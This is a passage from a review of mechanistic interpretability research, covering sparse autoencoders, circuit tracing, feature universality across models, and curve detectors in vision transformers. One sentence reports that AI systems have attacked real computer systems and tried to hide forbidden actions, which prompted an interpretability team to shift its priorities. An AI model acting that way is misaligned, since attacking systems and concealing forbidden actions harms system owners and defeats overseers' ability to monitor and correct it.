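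By January 2024 the team had applied the method to models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported features that respond to a concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. In an eight-layer model, the middle layers seemed to hold the most abstract features, though the team had searched for features relevant to safety rather than sampling at random.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much worse a model gets when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations at one point in the residual stream. By his estimate, the model usually becomes about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The figure is an extrapolation and applies to the autoencoders of that time, but it suggests that an autoencoder can miss a lot of what the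 model uses even when its individual features look convincing.

### Small image models are hard too

The difficulty of interpreting neurons may not come from language, even though language deals in more abstract things than edges and curves. The January 2024 update describes how the team, before turning to language models, tried to understand tiny networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each and no convolutions. The team expected them to be easier to understand than transformers, but the neurons looked meaningless.

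Autoencoders and similar methods did find interpretable features, mostly templates for different ways of drawing each digit. These had sensible effects on the output. For example, a "0" feature made the answer "0" more likely. But they could have been only clusters of similar pictures. To reconstruct the activations accurately, the team needed either almost as many features as there were images or many features active at once. Anthropic noted that researchers had made more progress on parts of InceptionV1 than on these much smaller networks. Superposition might explain this, or very small networks might not form clear concepts. Either way, the success with curve detectors didn't extend even to all image classifiers.

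### Circuits for a single prompt

Learned features gave researchers new units to build circuits from, but the connections between them were harder to interpret. In work on transformers, a circuit often means a small subgraph of the model's components that accounts for some behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that these components are commonly whole attention heads and MLP layers. Circuits built this way leave out most of the detail, because such large components usually do several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used learned features as the components instead, and built thousands of circuits automatically.

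A feature from a sparse autoencoder is typically a combination of many neurons, so to trace its effect on a later feature, a researcher has to follow all of those neurons through the activation functions in between. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It avoids this problem because it replaces the layer, and its features connect to one another through ordinary weights.

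Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) built on this idea. Its method runs the model on one prompt, records where every attention head reads from, and holds those attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature, before its activation function, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activation times a connection strength. Drawing the important contributions as arrows gives a graph of how the model reached its answer.

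Such a graph describes the network's behavior on only one prompt. The curve circuit is more general because the weights between two curve neurons are the same for every image. An arrow in a prompt's graph depends on which features were active and where the attention heads read from, so it may disappear with a different prompt. To make a general claim, researchers have to compare many graphs or return to the weights.

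Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why the heads attend to those tokens. With an induction head, a graph for the second "Durs" could show information flowing from the first "ley" to the prediction, but not how the head found "ley", which is the interesting part of the algorithm. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges this gap and suggests studying the QK circuits separately, as the 2021 paper did.

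Attention heads may not be clean units either. Anthropic's researchers trained a toy model with two heads to reproduce the work of five, and it learned to spread the five tasks over both heads. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence that real language models also spread tasks over several heads.

Another doubt is that the transcoder only approximates the original model. Goodfire, a company, tested the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* on GPT-2's ability to judge whether one number is greater than another, which earlier researchers had explained. It found much of the expected structure, but also some differences. Goodfire saw this as support for the method, but noted that a sparse substitute may break a computation down differently from the model itself.

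### Training models with readable circuits

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI returned to the idea of changing the model by training transformers with sparse weights, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks they had designed, they removed the parts of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits often contained neurons with a natural meaning and a small number of connections that people could follow.

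Limiting a model's connections makes it harder for the model to spread a computation over many neurons. Bricken and colleagues had abandoned a different approach, which limited how many neurons could be active at once. The results look more like the Circuits thread than most other work on transformers, since the units are the model's own and the connections are its actual weights. But they come from models built for the purpose, and they explain an ordinary transformer only if the two kinds learn similar circuits.

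Direct analysis also still works on small models that haven't had this training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied a transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers. It used the 2021 method of splitting a model into paths to draw a graph of 23 connections. The model can solve its task in four ways, and the study found strong evidence that a sparse circuit is responsible for each.

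### The dispute over bottom-up reverse engineering

Some critics think mechanistic interpretability is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that no short explanation of a large model's behavior is likely to exist. If a paragraph could capture the behavior, engineers could probably build a far simpler model that does the same job. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A summary also omits unusual cases, which can matter most for safety.

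The one-layer transformer supports part of this argument, because even a complete account of it contained billions of numbers. But the argument is weaker against explanations of particular mechanisms. An induction head has a short description that makes correct predictions, even though the model containing it has no such description. Neither the induction heads nor the difficulties with MLP layers show how much of a large model consists of mechanisms that can be described this way.

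In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) had already described a role for circuits that doesn't require a short summary. He compared them to the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms, but they can go back to them to check a proof. Researchers could likewise study a model at a higher level and use circuits to check what they find.

Olah thought such checks were necessary because people who look for a concept in a network often find it whether or not the network uses it. For instance, an image classifier may detect dog heads in one layer by combining snouts, fur and eyes detected in the layer before. A researcher who trains a simple classifier on the earlier layer's activations will find a "dog head detector" there too, but tracing the circuit would show that the network doesn't combine the parts until the next layer.

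This is a good reason to want circuits, but it doesn't show that researchers can find them. Circuits are a useful foundation only if people can use them to check the claims they care about, and Olah's plan depended on solving superposition first. He described the larger goal of using interpretability to rule out dangerous behavior as speculative, with a significant chance of failure.

Two of the main research teams have since moved away from full reverse engineering. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had spent the past year shifting to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and to measuring progress by experiment. Nanda had co-written the 2021 framework.

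Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the team needs to find out why. These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if full reverse engineering were possible in the long run.

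Some newer methods don't trace circuits. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes to a layer's activations affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that gives less weight to noisy cases and filters out spurious readouts. This version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a fact the model needs but never writes down, but it doesn't explain how the model computed them. Researchers still study connections between features, though. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing that feature will change the model's behavior.

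## Comparisons across models and architectures

Olah's group worked out the curve circuit in a single network. To argue that the same features form elsewhere, they showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3 and in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. All of these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs, so the shared features might come from the shared design rather than from a general tendency of neural networks.

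Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah's group did not think this showed that the networks had learned the same features. A fur detector and a dog-body detector will fire for many of the same photographs even though they are different features. A proper test would first establish what the features are in several models, using the sort of evidence the group collected for curves, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. For curve detectors, that means finding the arcs of positive weights and the inhibition from opposing curves in every model.

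This is a demanding standard, and models can be alike in weaker ways. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that two models might give the same outputs, compute them with the same algorithm, or hold the same information without having individual parts that do the same job.

### Was InceptionV1 unusually easy to read?

Even if other models contain similar features, people may find them harder to recognize. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. It tested 84 randomly chosen units from each model, using the task from Borowski and colleagues' study of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as examples and chose between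 two new photographs. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier than InceptionV1, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million made no practical difference.

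The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and people who had seen feature visualizations instead of photographs did little better than guessing.

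A follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images look. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 across the original models and 0.80 across individual units. InceptionV1 scored highest of 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. Much of the difference between models came from a subset of units that seemed uninterpretable, rather than from all units being slightly harder to interpret.

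The task has a flaw, however, because people can rule out a photograph that resembles the weakly activating examples without knowing what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit detects. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but ViT-B/32's score is further above its baseline. The automated score copies the same task, so it may have the same flaw. Colin and colleagues did not run the control on InceptionV1, so its first place is in some doubt.

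In their own tests, participants either clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature was active or described the feature in words, so there was no wrong answer to eliminate. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the final layers of six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance performance is 50, a model trained on labeled images scored 86. Four models of similar size with broader kinds of training scored between 71 and 80. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. That might help explain why people could interpret curve detectors so easily, but six models is a very small sample, and the 2023 study had found no reliable link of this kind for single units.

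InceptionV1 was therefore probably a favorable place to start, though not an outlier. These experiments measure only how easily people can guess what activates a unit, so they don't show whether other models build their features in the same way.

### Curve detectors in vision transformers

A vision transformer is a harder test of universality than another convolutional network, because its attention heads can compare image patches at any distance from each other. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined three vision transformers. One was trained on labeled images, as InceptionV1 was. DINOv2 was trained on unlabeled images, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

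The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, then labeled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a separate blind test that mixed features with raw neurons, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as those for vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret. As in InceptionV1, early features detected colors and lines, and later ones detected objects and their parts.

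Some early features had no counterpart in the Circuits thread. One fired for L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fell within a single patch. Others fired for a fixed position in the image regardless of its content. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it is less likely to learn features like these.

The study also found curve detectors. To test them, the researchers drew curves at many angles and curvatures and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. Every detector in the second layer preferred a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle, as Olah's group had found in InceptionV1. The evidence is weaker than for InceptionV1 because a feature's strongest response shows that some curve at that angle activates it, but not how reliably curves do. The study also has no equivalent of the hundreds of hand-labeled photographs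 or the handwritten circuit used for InceptionV1.

To trace how a curve feature forms, the researchers estimated the influence of each earlier feature u on each later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the quantity to explain, such as the activation of the curve feature, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The first factor is the effect on m of a small change in d, the second is the effect on d of a small change in u, and the last is how far u is from its median. Starting from the feature of interest, the method keeps the most influential features in the previous layer, then repeats the step from those features.

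For a feature that detects the upper half of a curve, this produced a path from color contrast to lines, then to a simpler curve detector, and finally to the feature itself. The researchers call this path mechanistically similar to the circuits in InceptionV1, and they found comparable circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP.

They tested the method itself on a different problem, explaining why a model assigns an image to a class. In this case m is the model's score for the class minus its average score for all classes. Faithfulness is

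(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that no features are kept. If the full model scores 12, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/10, or 70%. The published figures average this over circuits of many sizes, and count anything above 100% as 100%, so they don't describe any one circuit. The results for 1,500 images were:

| Model | Circuits of learned features | Circuits of neurons | Random features |
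|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

Learned features are clearly better units than neurons here, as one might expect in a residual stream with no privileged basis. The method of choosing circuits also mattered a lot. The model trained on labels scored 74.2% before the researchers corrected for noisy gradients and 94.1% afterward.

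A circuit can reproduce a model's answer even if some of its arrows are wrong. The researchers therefore also removed a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much its later features weakened. In the model trained on labels, they weakened by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. This is evidence that the arrows are correct, but it is weaker than the evidence the faithfulness scores provide for the choice of features.

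Editing the model gave more direct evidence. One circuit showed that the model used graffiti to recognize freight cars, because the two often appear together in ImageNet. The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model's score for telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 out of 1. Its overall accuracy barely changed.

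The curve result does not meet the test that Olah's group proposed. The method averages each feature's activity over all patches, which discards the spatial layout, so it cannot reveal arcs like those in InceptionV1's weights. It also skips the attention heads and MLP layers that do the computation, so it can show that line features contribute to a curve feature but not how the model computes whether the lines are in the right places. The researchers present circuits for a few selected features and do not count how many curve features form this way. The study is good evidence that similar features appear in a similar order in a very different architecture, but whether the same mechanism produces them is still unknown.

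### Networks trained more than once

Small networks allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group operations, which combine two elements into a third, as in adding hours on a clock. They found that the networks represent each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements.

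On a clock with seven hours, for example, a network can represent each hour as a rotation of 1/7 of a turn. Then 3 + 5 becomes 8/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 1, the right answer. Using 2/7 of a turn per hour works equally well for this task, since 3 + 5 becomes 16/7, or two full turns plus 2/7, which is again the position for 1.

The networks drew on the same family of solutions, but which solutions each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues called this mixed evidence for universality. Someone who understood one network would know what solutions to look for in the next, but would still have to check which ones it had learned. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work on toy models in which several algorithms can do the same task.

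Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons in language models under the conditions most likely to reveal them. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random initial weights. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. To check that the match depended on individual neurons, they subtracted the correlation they got after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other models.

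In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had matches in models trained from different random seeds. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. If so few neurons match when only the seed changes, a catalog of neurons from one language model will be of little use for another.

The neurons that did match were unusually easy to understand. They fired rarely, and most belonged to a few families, such as neurons for a particular word, a grammatical form or a part of the world. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fired for the letter and, less strongly, for tokens beginning with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that over 80% of them stayed universal from one stage to the next. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

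The models were also more alike in how types of neurons were distributed across their layers. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that make some group of tokens more likely became increasingly common from about the halfway point. Near the very end, neurons that make a group of tokens less likely outnumbered them. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

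Correlation has the weakness that Olah's group described, so some of the matching neurons may not represent the same feature. A search for matching neurons would also miss any feature that two models share but spread over different combinations of neurons.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Comparing learned features instead of neurons should avoid that error, but only if training an autoencoder repeatedly on one model produces consistent features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what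 the model uses.

Small autoencoders can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied the same test to one with only 15 features. It paired features from different runs and counted a pair as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% matched. But 15 features can describe only the broadest patterns in a language model, so this result doesn't show that the large autoencoders researchers use to study detailed circuits are consistent.

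Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the features that reappear with those that don't. Across several models, layers and types of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

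However, the unstable features still had some structure in common. Suppose a model stores some information in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with two perpendicular directions, and another with the same pair rotated by 30 degrees. Both pairs describe the same plane even though their directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of agreement, and reproduced it in artificial data whose true structure they knew. Comparing individual features can therefore make two descriptions look more different than they are.

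These studies compare autoencoders, not separately trained models. Two autoencoders may find different features even in the same model, so a failure to match features between two models is weak evidence against universality.

### Feature families and the shapes beneath them

Different models might share a way of organizing features rather than the features themselves. Families like InceptionV1's curve detectors, which together cover the full circle of orientations, could form wherever a model represents a quantity that varies continuously. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023 modeled this pattern with a toy problem.

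A simple calculation shows why the number of features in such a family can mislead. Suppose a network stores the orientation θ of a curve as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A detector for orientation θᵢ can read this point with

aᵢ = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ) − 0.8)

A curve detector fires only when the curve is within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten such detectors, 36 degrees apart, cover the whole circle, and about two fire for any given curve. Someone who studied them one at a time would list ten features, although the network stores a single point in two dimensions. Twenty detectors would fit just as well, and so would ten with every preferred orientation shifted by 18 degrees. An autoencoder can learn only one of these sets, and another autoencoder may learn a different one.

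A plain circle represents angles crudely because it puts nearby orientations at almost the same position. They are further apart when there are extra dimensions in which the position goes around two or three times for each full turn of the orientation. The loop that Fel and colleagues found for InceptionV1's curves has components of this kind.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a related structure in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A manifold here is a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface, in the space of activations. The paper examines how the model predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens of varying length rather than characters.

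The model has a family of features that each fire over a certain range of character counts, with overlapping ranges that together cover the whole line. The underlying representation of the count is a position along a curved path in a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this path to line it up with a similar one for the line's width, which lets the model estimate how much room is left. The researchers tested this explanation by altering the model's internal representations. They also used it to find character sequences that disrupt the count, similar to optical illusions in human vision.

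Claude's character-count features partly resemble curve detectors. In both cases, overlapping detectors divide up a continuous quantity, and the activations trace a curved path as that quantity changes. The path for orientation is a loop because orientation returns to its starting point after a full turn, whereas the path for character count, which only increases, has two ends. The symmetry also differs, because rotating a curve gives another equally ordinary curve, but no similar transformation turns the feature for 10 characters into the feature for 60. Claude also compares two quantities using attention, which InceptionV1 lacks.

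Researchers disagree about how much the separate features matter once they know the shape. Fel and colleagues treat the shape as the real unit, while *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* uses both descriptions. Features are easier to find than shapes when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, and features helped the researchers discover that the model was counting. The shape gives a simpler account of the computation, because one twist replaces many connections between individual features.
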